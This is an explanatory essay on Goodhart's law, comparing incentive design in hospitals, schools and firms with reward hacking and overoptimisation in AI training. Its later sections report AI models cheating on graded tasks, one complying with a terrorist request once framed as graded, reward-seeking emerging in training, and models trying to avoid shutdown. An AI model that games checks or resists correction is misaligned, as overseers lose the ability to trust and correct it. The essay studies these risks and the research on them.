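Past data are a poor substitute for a trial. A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates this. In it, a website's recommendations gradually shift what its users say they want, and the measure used to choose the recommendation algorithm underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest measured score got 986. They call the example suggestive, not compelling, and the gap depends on the details they chose.

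### Other people's aims

In a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that this supposedly happened, but it illustrates adversarial failure well. Before the reward, nobody had a reason to breed cobras, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. No amount of earlier data would have shown that breeding mattered, because almost nobody had done it.

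People can exploit a measure even if nobody pays them for a high score. Suppose a ministry plans to expand the highest-scoring clinics on a shortlist drawn up by a drug company. The company shortlists clinics that prescribe its drug and whose scores happen to be too high. Every clinic reports honestly and the ministry follows its own rule, but the ministry still expands clinics that suit the company, which has used the errors in the measure to steer the choice.

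The designer has to list everyone who gains from a high score, or from the decisions that depend on it, and work out the easiest way for each of them to raise it. If a bounty is paid for cobras and breeding one takes less effort than catching one, people will breed them. People who do the work usually know these methods. An A&E nurse could probably name several ways of stopping the clock on the four-hour target that a statistician would never think of.

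### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

A measure can fail even if it has no errors and nobody wants to cheat. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of features that people care about. Raising any feature advances the goal but uses more resources, and a single resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. Each feature has a floor below which it can't fall. The proxy omits at least one feature and rises with every feature it includes.

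Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the goal is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose every floor is zero, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the algorithm shifts attention towards the proxy, the total can rise to 20, with every feature at 5. The algorithm continues past that point because it can still raise the proxy. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

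Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising the proxy always drives every omitted feature to its floor. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while diversity is still above its floor. The algorithm could lower diversity slightly, which would free some attention without changing the proxy, because the proxy doesn't include diversity. The algorithm could then use that attention to raise revenue a little, which would raise the proxy. This contradicts the assumption that the proxy was at its maximum. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

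The proof depends on the assumption that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources that can raise the proxy. This is often true of features that use money or staff time. The features at risk are those that use resources that could otherwise raise the proxy. A volunteer hospital choir uses nothing that could shorten a wait in A&E, so a waiting-time target gives managers no reason to close it. Some omitted features even improve the proxy. Clean wards prevent infections, which frees beds, so a manager who cares only about waiting times still has a reason to keep the wards clean.

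### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving the omitted features to their floors isn't necessarily bad overall, because the gain elsewhere might be worth more. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when it is harmful, using an example with two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is

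2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x = 4.25, because 2^4.25 is about 19. Whether this does harm depends on where the world starts. The goal falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it starts at (2, 2).

The exchange between the features gets steadily worse near the end:

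| y | Highest possible x | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of y gains only 0.08 of x. Even from (2, 2), an optimiser that keeps y unchanged for as long as possible passes through (4, 2), where the goal is 6, before the goal falls to 4.25. It ends better off than it started but loses most of its gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness to identify harmful cases. It concerns the set of states that are feasible when the floors are ignored and that put the goal at or above a given level. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded for every level, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. They prove that if and only if compactness holds, every incomplete proxy can push the goal below any level, provided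 that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, x would rise only to 4.32 and the goal would end at −5.68.

Neth's first objection is that the theorem describes what would happen if the floor were low enough, but the actual floor may not be. In the example compactness holds, yet maximising the proxy from (2, 2) improves the goal. The second objection is that compactness rules out any goal with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the goal x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks every state in the same order but never falls below zero. This relabelling of the scale makes compactness fail, although the proxy leads to the same corner and people dislike it just as much, so compactness is a poor test of harm.

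Neth offers two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every affordable state in which it sits at its floor is worse than the present.

Maximising the proxy can't produce the best result if Minimal Balance holds, and it will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds whatever the starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 has a total above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2), where the total is only 4.

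To apply Actual Balance, a designer can ask whether any achievable gain elsewhere could make up for an omitted feature falling as low as it can go. In a hospital, such gains could probably make up for the worst waiting-room decoration, but surely not for the worst diagnostic accuracy. A hospital therefore should not maximise a waiting-time measure that ignores accuracy if the two compete for doctors' time. The answer also depends on how low the feature can fall. If a law kept y at 2 or above, maximising the proxy would lead to (4, 2), and the goal would end at 6 instead of 4.25.

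Neth also shows how to decide whether a missing feature is worth measuring. In the example, the best state has a value of 6.64 and the state that maximises the proxy has a value of 4.25, so using the proxy loses about 2.4. Finding the true goal and maximising it instead is worthwhile if the effort reduces the value achieved by less than that.

### Including everything with the wrong weights

Adding y to the proxy may not be enough, because the proxy can still give y the wrong weight. The restaurant agent, for example, gave up satisfaction to serve more meals. A state is efficient if nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that optimizing a badly weighted proxy can lead to any efficient state, including the one that people like least. Optimizing such a proxy does at least always move towards the efficient states.

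In Neth's example, the weights have to be badly wrong to do that much damage. If the proxy counts x as four times as important as y, maximising it leads to (4, 2), where the goal's value is 6 out of a possible 6.64. y falls to zero, as it does when the proxy omits it, only if the proxy gives x at least nineteen times the weight of y. Including a feature with a rough weight can therefore be much better than leaving it out.

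Cross and colleagues also calculate how many mistakes a proxy can contain before it might lead to the worst outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes. If people regard none of them as perfect, a mistake about just one can be enough, as with the railway switches. If people regard 99 as perfect and the rest are not all equally good, the proxy has to be wrong about at least 100. By this measure, optimising a proxy is safer for a task that many outcomes would satisfy completely, such as delivering a parcel by noon, than for a goal that always leaves room for improvement.

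### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer might want a proxy that is simpler than the goal but never conflicts with it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a goal "hackable" if some behavior A scores higher than another behavior B on the proxy but lower on the goal. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the goal score.

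They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since any plan that scores higher on the proxy is at least as good for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot will choose to clean the attic alone over cleaning both other rooms. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single included room, a condition that few hospital measures would meet.

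Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose that under plan A the robot cleans the attic with 60% probability and does nothing else, while under plan B it cleans the attic with 50% probability and always cleans the kitchen. A scores 0.6 on the proxy and B scores 0.5, but B is worth 1.5 to the owner and A only 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can choose any random mixture of behaviours, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the goal does and those that give everything the same score. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic plans doesn't help.

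They prove that a finite list of plans always has some unhackable proxy that differs from the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that the records of how often each plan takes each action in each situation must not all lie on one straight line. This excludes only unusual cases. Limiting the choice to a short list of permitted plans can therefore make a simple measure safe when it would be unsafe under a free choice, but the theorem does not guarantee that any particular simple measure will be safe.

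Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if some elaborate behaviour would solve climate change but wash fewer dishes, even though no robot would discover that behaviour while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also will not necessarily be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what a designer needs to predict. Its definition starts from a baseline, such as the way people drive now, under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to behaviour that is worse for the goal than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Like Actual Balance, the *Correlated Proxies* definition compares the result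 with the present. In Neth's example, the proxy is hackable wherever the world starts, but maximising it from (2, 2) would not count as hacking under this definition, because the goal ends up higher.

### How soon the failure comes

The theorems about omitted features describe where optimisation ends. Neth notes that predicting how quickly it gets there would require further assumptions about the path. Many proxies help for a while, and some never do any harm. Marklund and colleagues call the benefit of limited optimisation "Goldilocks' law". Neth suggests stopping when things get worse, if that can be detected. A manager might also replace the measure before the omitted features fall very far.

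Experiments give some idea of how often proxies fail, though only for the proxies that researchers choose to test. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for nine simulated settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some of these experiments, performance on the goal rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A designer who has watched both rise for months can't assume that the next increase will be safe, especially when about to switch to a stronger optimisation algorithm.

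## Choosing how strongly to reward or optimise a measure

A measure can do good or harm depending on how much pressure people are under to raise it, or how strongly an algorithm optimises it. Using the same measure, a ministry can publish each hospital's four-hour figure, tie 1% of the hospital's budget to it, or dismiss chief executives who miss the target. An algorithm's designer can similarly choose how many options it searches, how long it trains and how far it may move from its original behaviour.

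### Paying for one task out of two

The traditional economic case for weak bonuses concerns luck. Suppose an employer pays a worker a share b of the value of their output, which depends partly on effort and partly on chance. The best share is

b = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant and σ² is the variance due to chance. With no luck involved, the worker should keep every extra pound. If r × c × σ² is 1, the worker should keep half.

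Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) showed that the best bonus can be zero even when luck plays no part. Suppose a worker gladly works ten hours a day and doesn't mind how they are divided between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task. With no bonus, the worker spends five hours on each, as the employer asks, and the work is worth 5. If the employer offers 10p for each hour's worth of the measured task, the worker moves the other five hours to it to earn more, and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. A bonus of 1p would have the same effect.

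The collapse is this abrupt because the worker doesn't care which task they do. Suppose instead that moving d hours away from an even split bothers the worker as much as losing d² pounds. With a bonus of £2 an hour, the worker moves one hour, and the value falls only to 4.9. At £6 they move three hours and the value falls to 4, and at £10 they move all five and it falls to zero. How much damage a small bonus does therefore depends on how easily people can shift their effort.

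In both cases the bonus gains nothing, because the worker still works ten hours. A bonus can help if it leads the worker to work more and the tasks support each other. Holmström and Milgrom discuss teachers, whose pupils need both basic skills that tests can measure and curiosity that tests miss. If good explanations make both easier to teach, a teacher may keep spending equal time on each. If a bonus for test scores then led the teacher to work two extra hours, the teacher would spend six hours on each, worth 6.

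Employers can also assign the measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers. Suppose one worker spends ten hours on the measured task and another spends ten on the unmeasured one, and their joint output is √(10 × 10) = 10. A bonus that persuades the first to work twelve hours raises output to about 11 without taking any hours from the unmeasured task. This only works if different people can do the two tasks. A school, for example, can't easily hire one teacher to teach arithmetic and another to make pupils curious about it.

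George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) analyses measures that reward some of the wrong actions. Suppose a clinic's staff can work on care, which benefits patients and raises the measure, or on gaming, which only raises the measure. An amount a of either takes effort valued at a²/2, and the ministry pays b for each point on the measure. The staff will then do an amount b of each. Patients gain b and the total effort is valued at b², so the net benefit is b − b². This is highest at a rate of 0.5, where it is 0.25. At a rate of 1, the full value of a point of care, the effort spent on gaming cancels the whole net benefit of care. If gaming were impossible, a rate of 1 would be best.

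More generally, if f lists how much each action raises the goal and g lists how much it raises the measure, the best rate in Baker's model without luck is (f · g)/(g · g). To set this rate, the ministry has to know what the staff could do to raise the measure, and how much of that would help patients. A close correlation between measure and goal in past data is not enough.

### The same choice in machine learning

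An algorithm's designer can set the strength of optimisation with a single number. Marklund and colleagues write it as λ and have the system choose probabilities P for its possible plans so as to maximise

λ × (average proxy score) − D(P, P₀)

where P₀ is the system's starting behaviour and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far P has moved from it. When λ is zero, the system keeps its starting behaviour. As λ grows, only the proxy score matters.

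Consider again the language model with three possible replies, of which C, the worst, is rare but has the highest proxy score. The formula gives these averages:

| λ | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Moderate pressure replaces B with A, which is better. Once B is almost gone, more pressure can only replace A with C. Between λ = 30 and λ = 300, the proxy score rises by just 0.02, while quality halves.

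The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, explains the turning point. As λ rises, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the proxy score across the model's current replies. Quality therefore rises as long as higher-scoring replies are better on average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on language models and illustrates it with a toy system whose reward depends on a hidden quality. A second trait, which did not affect the reward, spread when it was positively correlated with that quality and declined when the correlation was negative. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it.

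*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality rises and then falls as a model is optimised more strongly against a proxy. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the goal. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, optimised against those proxies, and treated the large model's score as the true score. When they drew many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. This peaks at d = α/(2β). With reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the true score followed d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more ratings gave better results. The constants α and β were fitted to those particular models, so a developer can't use them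 to decide when to stop training a current model.

### Over-optimisation in current training

Much of the reinforcement learning in current systems rewards a model for passing automatic checks, such as a program's tests, rather than for scoring well with a second model that predicts people's opinions. Some of the checks are faulty, and some of the tasks cannot be done honestly, so the model earns a reward only if it cheats.

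Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of their model Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. This version cheated often and inventively on graded tasks. But it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests, however, when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. The damage was therefore limited to graded tasks, but almost any request can be presented as a graded task.

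Stronger models don't necessarily cheat more. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the results of a test by the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training harder, because the developers may also have repaired faulty tasks or trained their models not to cheat. Even the lowest rate could matter in heavy use. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independent of the others, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

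### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model can earn rewards by learning each task, or by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. The second strategy is called reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post based on a toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

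Training on many tasks can favour reward-seeking over strategies that each suit only one task, even if reward-seeking starts out rare. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round raises the weight of every strategy that would earn a reward in that round by 1%. Reward-seeking works on every task but starts with one ten-thousandth of the weight of each single-task strategy. If all the rounds use the same task, reward-seeking and that task's own strategy grow equally, so reward-seeking stays negligible. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 tasks, each task's own strategy is rewarded in ten rounds and grows by about 10%, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, ending with nearly twice the weight of any other strategy.

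In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. But varied training also favours honest abilities that work everywhere, such as arithmetic and careful reading, so narrowing it to limit reward-seeking would sacrifice those too. The argument also assumes that each task's own strategy is slow to learn, and reward-seeking would have less of an advantage if the model could learn that strategy in a few rounds.

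The evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

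### Ways to limit the pressure

When people do the work, employers usually use weak incentives. The employer needs to know how much people would do without a bonus, how easily they can move effort between tasks and whether doing one task helps with another. In the ten-hour example, an employer who assumed that a small bonus would have a small effect would lose everything.

Developers of AI systems often keep a new model close to a trusted one. This works only if the trusted model rarely does serious harm and the measure of distance counts harmful changes as large. With the three replies, always giving A is about 1 bit away from the starting behaviour and always giving C is 5.6 bits away, so a limit of 2 bits would allow the first and forbid the second. But the limit rules out always giving C only because C starts out rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a limit can fail when the proxy's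 errors have a heavy tail. Suppose one reply in a million mistakenly scores a billion points. If the new model gives that reply one time in a thousand, its average score rises by about a million points, yet it moves less than a hundredth of a bit from the starting behaviour.

Limiting how much more likely any plan can become avoids this problem. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed in *Quantilizers* choosing at random from the highest-scoring plans among those a trusted system would consider. If the choice is from the top 1%, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted system. A disaster that the trusted system would cause once in a million times then happens at most once in 10,000. The designer only needs to know how often the trusted system would choose disastrous plans, not which plans they are.

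Early stopping instead limits how long the optimisation runs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a stopping rule for designers who know roughly how far the proxy can differ from the goal. It treats the proxy and the goal as directions in a space of possible behaviour, and the designer supplies the largest possible angle between them. Optimisation stops once the angle between the proxy and the direction the system is actually moving reaches 90 degrees minus that limit. Until then, the system is still improving on every goal within the limit.

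Suppose a website's proxy is revenue, and its goal is revenue plus some weight, at most 1, times users' wellbeing. The angle between the proxy and the goal is then at most 45 degrees. At first the site can raise revenue without harming wellbeing. In the second stage, each extra unit of revenue lowers wellbeing by half a unit, and in the third, by two units. The direction of movement is 27 degrees from the proxy in the second stage and 63 degrees in the third, so the site stops before the third. If the true weight is 1, continuing would lose one unit of value for each unit of revenue. But continuing would gain half a unit if the true weight is a quarter, so in that case the site has stopped too soon. The guarantee depends on the designer's limit on the angle, which is hard to set if they don't know what the proxy leaves out.

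Stopping when the goal starts to decline requires less theory but more observation. Someone has to assess the goal without relying on the proxy, notice the decline in time and be able to undo it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue or change the training. A developer who saw quality fall from 0.86 to 0.78 could go back to a saved copy of the model, but a hospital can't undo a decline in the same way once nurses have left.

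### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which lightly optimising a proxy can help even when the proxy carries very little information. The system starts by choosing at random among the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. The average value of these plans is V₀. The theorem requires a finite number of plans and outcomes, and some chance that the plans in this set differ in true value. Then, for any information limit K above zero, optimising some proxy of at most K bits at some strength λ above zero gives a better result than V₀.

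The Price equation shows why this is possible. A very small λ changes the average true value by about λ times the covariance between the proxy score and the true value. A crude proxy can have a slightly positive covariance, and at very small λ the harmful effects are smaller than the resulting gain because they grow with the square of λ. In the example with three replies, setting λ to 1 raises quality by about 0.01.

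However, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and strength exist. It does not identify the best λ or guarantee that the gain will be worth having, and a proxy whose covariance starts out negative does harm as soon as λ rises above zero. The theorem also relies on behaviour changing gradually as the pressure rises. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, even a tiny reward for the measured task makes the worker abandon the unmeasured one, so the employer cannot avoid the problem by keeping the reward small.

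### The case for a limit on general-purpose AI

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Contrary to a common assumption, a trained model falls short of its objective because its design can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and the training algorithm doesn't find the best available settings. The paper treats all three errors as zero or more, but the last can be negative, because stopping training before a model fits the quirks of its sample can produce a better model. The paper's conclusion still holds because the total error is almost certain to be above zero.

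The objective differs from what the developer wants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether optimising it eventually does harm depends on how its largest errors compare with the largest real gains. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't make this comparison because they lack a mathematical description of the goal, so nobody can tell beforehand at what point optimisation will start to do harm. Because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that the proxy doesn't penalise, they consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default.

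Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for things to get worse and then stop. Their reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from changing it. They expect strong optimisation to favour these behaviours, so the system may be able to resist correction by the time the developer notices a decline. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's size so that it can't improve beyond a certain point.

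Marklund and colleagues also see limits on optimisation as a way to avoid catastrophe, but warn that they reduce the value an AI system can produce. If large errors are rare enough compared with real gains, more optimisation keeps helping, and stopping early might mean missing a medical treatment that a stronger system would have found. The limit is also hard to set, because a developer who doesn't know the breaking point can't tell whether a margin is too small or needlessly large.

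The worst case also rests on contested premises. Disastrous errors may be unlikely even if they can't be ruled out, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed mostly free of the heavy tails that cause the worst results. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable, as well as experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down. Those experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that further optimisation will make it general. The Claude model that Anthropic trained to cheat refused to "go rogue" unless the researchers turned the request into a graded task, which is some evidence against a simple path from gaming to loss of control. The argument for limiting optimisation is therefore strongest where a failure would be irreversible, because even a fairly small chance of losing control could then outweigh the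 benefits of further training.

Developers who accept the need for a limit would still have to agree on how to measure optimisation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a shared cap based on pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 that this measure leaves out too much, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, so a cap on loss would have restricted it before the more capable o3.

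Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the figure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended task. Much like Holmström and Milgrom's worker, developers would move their effort to wherever the rule leaves them better off. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

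## Designing measures that are harder to game

Weakening the pressure on a measure limits gaming, but it also gives up some of the good the measure could do. A designer can instead change the measure so that gaming is harder or less profitable. Manheim sets out a process with six steps:

1. Learn how the system works, what causes what, and whom the measure will affect.
2. Identify the goals, including long-term ones.
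3. Decide which properties matter most, such as low cost, simplicity, quick feedback, fairness or resistance to corruption.
4. List possible measures and what each one leaves out.
5. Plan how to use the measures, and imagine how they could fail.
6. Set a date for reviewing them, and decide what would trigger an earlier review.

The fifth step includes "pre-gaming", in which designers look for ways to cheat their own measure before anyone else does. But closing every gap they find can do harm. A school that rewards teachers for hours in the classroom discourages them from planning lessons. If it then prescribes hours of planning, teachers lose the freedom to spend their time where it helps most.

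The process may also show that no available measure is good enough to base rewards on. Manheim thinks a mediocre reward scheme introduced too early is often far worse than none. A manager can still use the measures as feedback, for instance to pair struggling people with colleagues who can help.

### Secrecy, randomisation and judging afterwards

Manheim describes four devices against gaming: keeping the measure secret, randomising it, choosing it after the fact, and using several measures at once.

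Exams rely on secrecy. Pupils know the subject but not the questions, so they have to study the whole subject. Secrecy works only if people understand the goal, and it works best the first time, because people gradually infer the measure from who gets rewarded. Exam boards therefore write new questions every year. Officials who know the measure can also leak it, and keeping it secret may conflict with a legal duty to be transparent.

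Choosing at random which measure to reward can make gaming unprofitable. Suppose a ministry tracks ten measures of hospital care and pays a £10,000 bonus for a good result on one of them. A hospital can raise any one measure with a trick that costs £2,000. If it knows which measure counts, it makes a profit of £8,000. If the ministry picks the measure at random at the end of the year, the trick has a one-in-ten chance of working and earns £1,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Better care that raises all ten measures still earns the bonus every time. But a hospital that improves on nine measures may miss the bonus because the tenth was picked, which will seem unfair. And if the ministry raises the bonus to £100,000 to keep hospitals interested, the trick becomes profitable again.

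Officials who choose measures after seeing the results can ignore any that people have gamed, but they can also favour their friends, and the people they are judging have to wait for feedback. Manheim suggests announcing a list of measures in advance and allowing officials only to drop some or change their weights afterwards, ideally through an uninvolved third party. People then know that a measure they game may not count.

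### Audits as a deterrent

Suppose an A&E department earns £200 for each patient who leaves within four hours, and a clerk can falsify the departure time of a patient who stayed longer. Auditors check a random 2% of records, recognise every false one they check, and fine the department £5,000 for each. A false entry then costs £100 in fines on average, so it is still worth making. If the auditors check 5% of records, the average fine rises to £250 and falsification loses money. Gaming pays only while

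gain > chance of detection × penalty

The ministry could also keep checking 2% of records and raise the fine above £10,000. That saves on auditors but makes their mistakes more expensive. If an honest department sees 10,000 patients a year, the auditors check 200 of its records. If they wrongly judge 1% of these to be false, the department pays two large fines a year.

The calculation also assumes that whoever discovers gaming will punish it. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes staff at Beta Corp. who secretly gamed a performance score called TechMetric. Their managers, who also wanted the score to rise, tended to praise people whose scores went up and told low scorers to seek advice from colleagues who were gaming heavily. An auditor therefore needs to have no stake in the result.

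Audits also deter only what the rules forbid. If staff move a patient to a corridor at three hours and fifty-five minutes and record it truthfully, the auditors will find nothing wrong. The ministry would have to change the rule, perhaps by stopping the clock only when the patient reaches a bed on a ward.

### Setting a cut-off that people will try to reach

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study how to judge people who will change their behaviour to suit the rule used to judge them. The number of books in a pupil's home, for example, is highly correlated with success at school, but if a school used it to choose pupils, parents could fill their attics with unread books. In the researchers' model, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then decides whether to change something to look better under that rule. Contestants do so only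 if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The Jury wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything.

An evaluator can allow for gaming by setting a higher cut-off, as in this example adapted from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). A college wants applicants with an ability of at least 50. Coaching raises their test scores without improving their ability, and each applicant is willing to pay for up to two extra points. A cut-off of 50 therefore admits applicants with an ability as low as 48, while a cut-off of 52 admits exactly the applicants the college wants.

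But qualified applicants with abilities between 50 and 52 now have to buy useless coaching. The correction also works only if everyone faces similar costs. If some families can afford five points of coaching, their children can get in with an ability of 47, while the college rejects a qualified applicant with an ability of 51 who can't afford any.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a rule whose accuracy is as close as the designer likes to the best possible. They assume that the cost of a change is the difference in price between what someone has and what they end up with, as with books. The rule accepts anyone whose features would cost at least a certain amount to acquire. It gives no weight to features that people can change for free, since everyone who benefits will change them. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, this approach outperformed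 a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the researchers had only rough estimates of the spammers' costs.

For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is provably NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the problem as a special case of forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, and also describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

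Hiding the cut-off may make things worse. Suppose the college keeps the cut-off of 52 secret, and applicants infer from past decisions that it is 51.5. Those between 49.5 and 51.5 buy just enough coaching to reach 51.5, while those between 51.5 and 52 think they are safe and buy none. The college rejects all of them, including every qualified applicant below 52, so a half-point error has shut out people across a two-point range.

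Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of opacity". It can be negative, because people's wrong guesses sometimes happen to correct the designer's errors. In their experiments on loan applications, however, it could be large, and secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections. The loss arises because a designer who hides the rule no longer knows how people will respond to it. If the designer can predict what people will guess, the usual methods work again.

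### Rewarding study instead of cheating

Hardt and colleagues treat every change people make as gaming. But a college would be glad if applicants raised their scores by studying, and a score that nobody could influence would give them no reason to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* when a scoring rule can lead people to put in the right kind of effort.

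In their main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. Suppose each hour of study raises both marks by 2 points. An hour spent cheating raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour spent copying answers raises only the homework mark, by 3. The teacher sees the marks but not how the student earned them. The student's grade then rises by the following amounts per hour:

| What the grade counts | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
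|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Homework only | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Half each | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Grading on either mark alone rewards dishonesty. A grade that combines the two, with the test counting for between one-third and two-thirds, rewards studying because studying raises both marks.

Weights can't help if cheating is too productive. Suppose cheating and copying each gain 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, earn the same 2 points on both marks and have 12 minutes left over. In general, the teacher can get the student to spend all their time studying only if

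(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when the condition fails, no rule that rewards higher marks will work. If any such rule works, a simple weighted sum works too. So a designer who can't find suitable weights should change what people can do, or what they gain by it, instead of trying a more elaborate formula.

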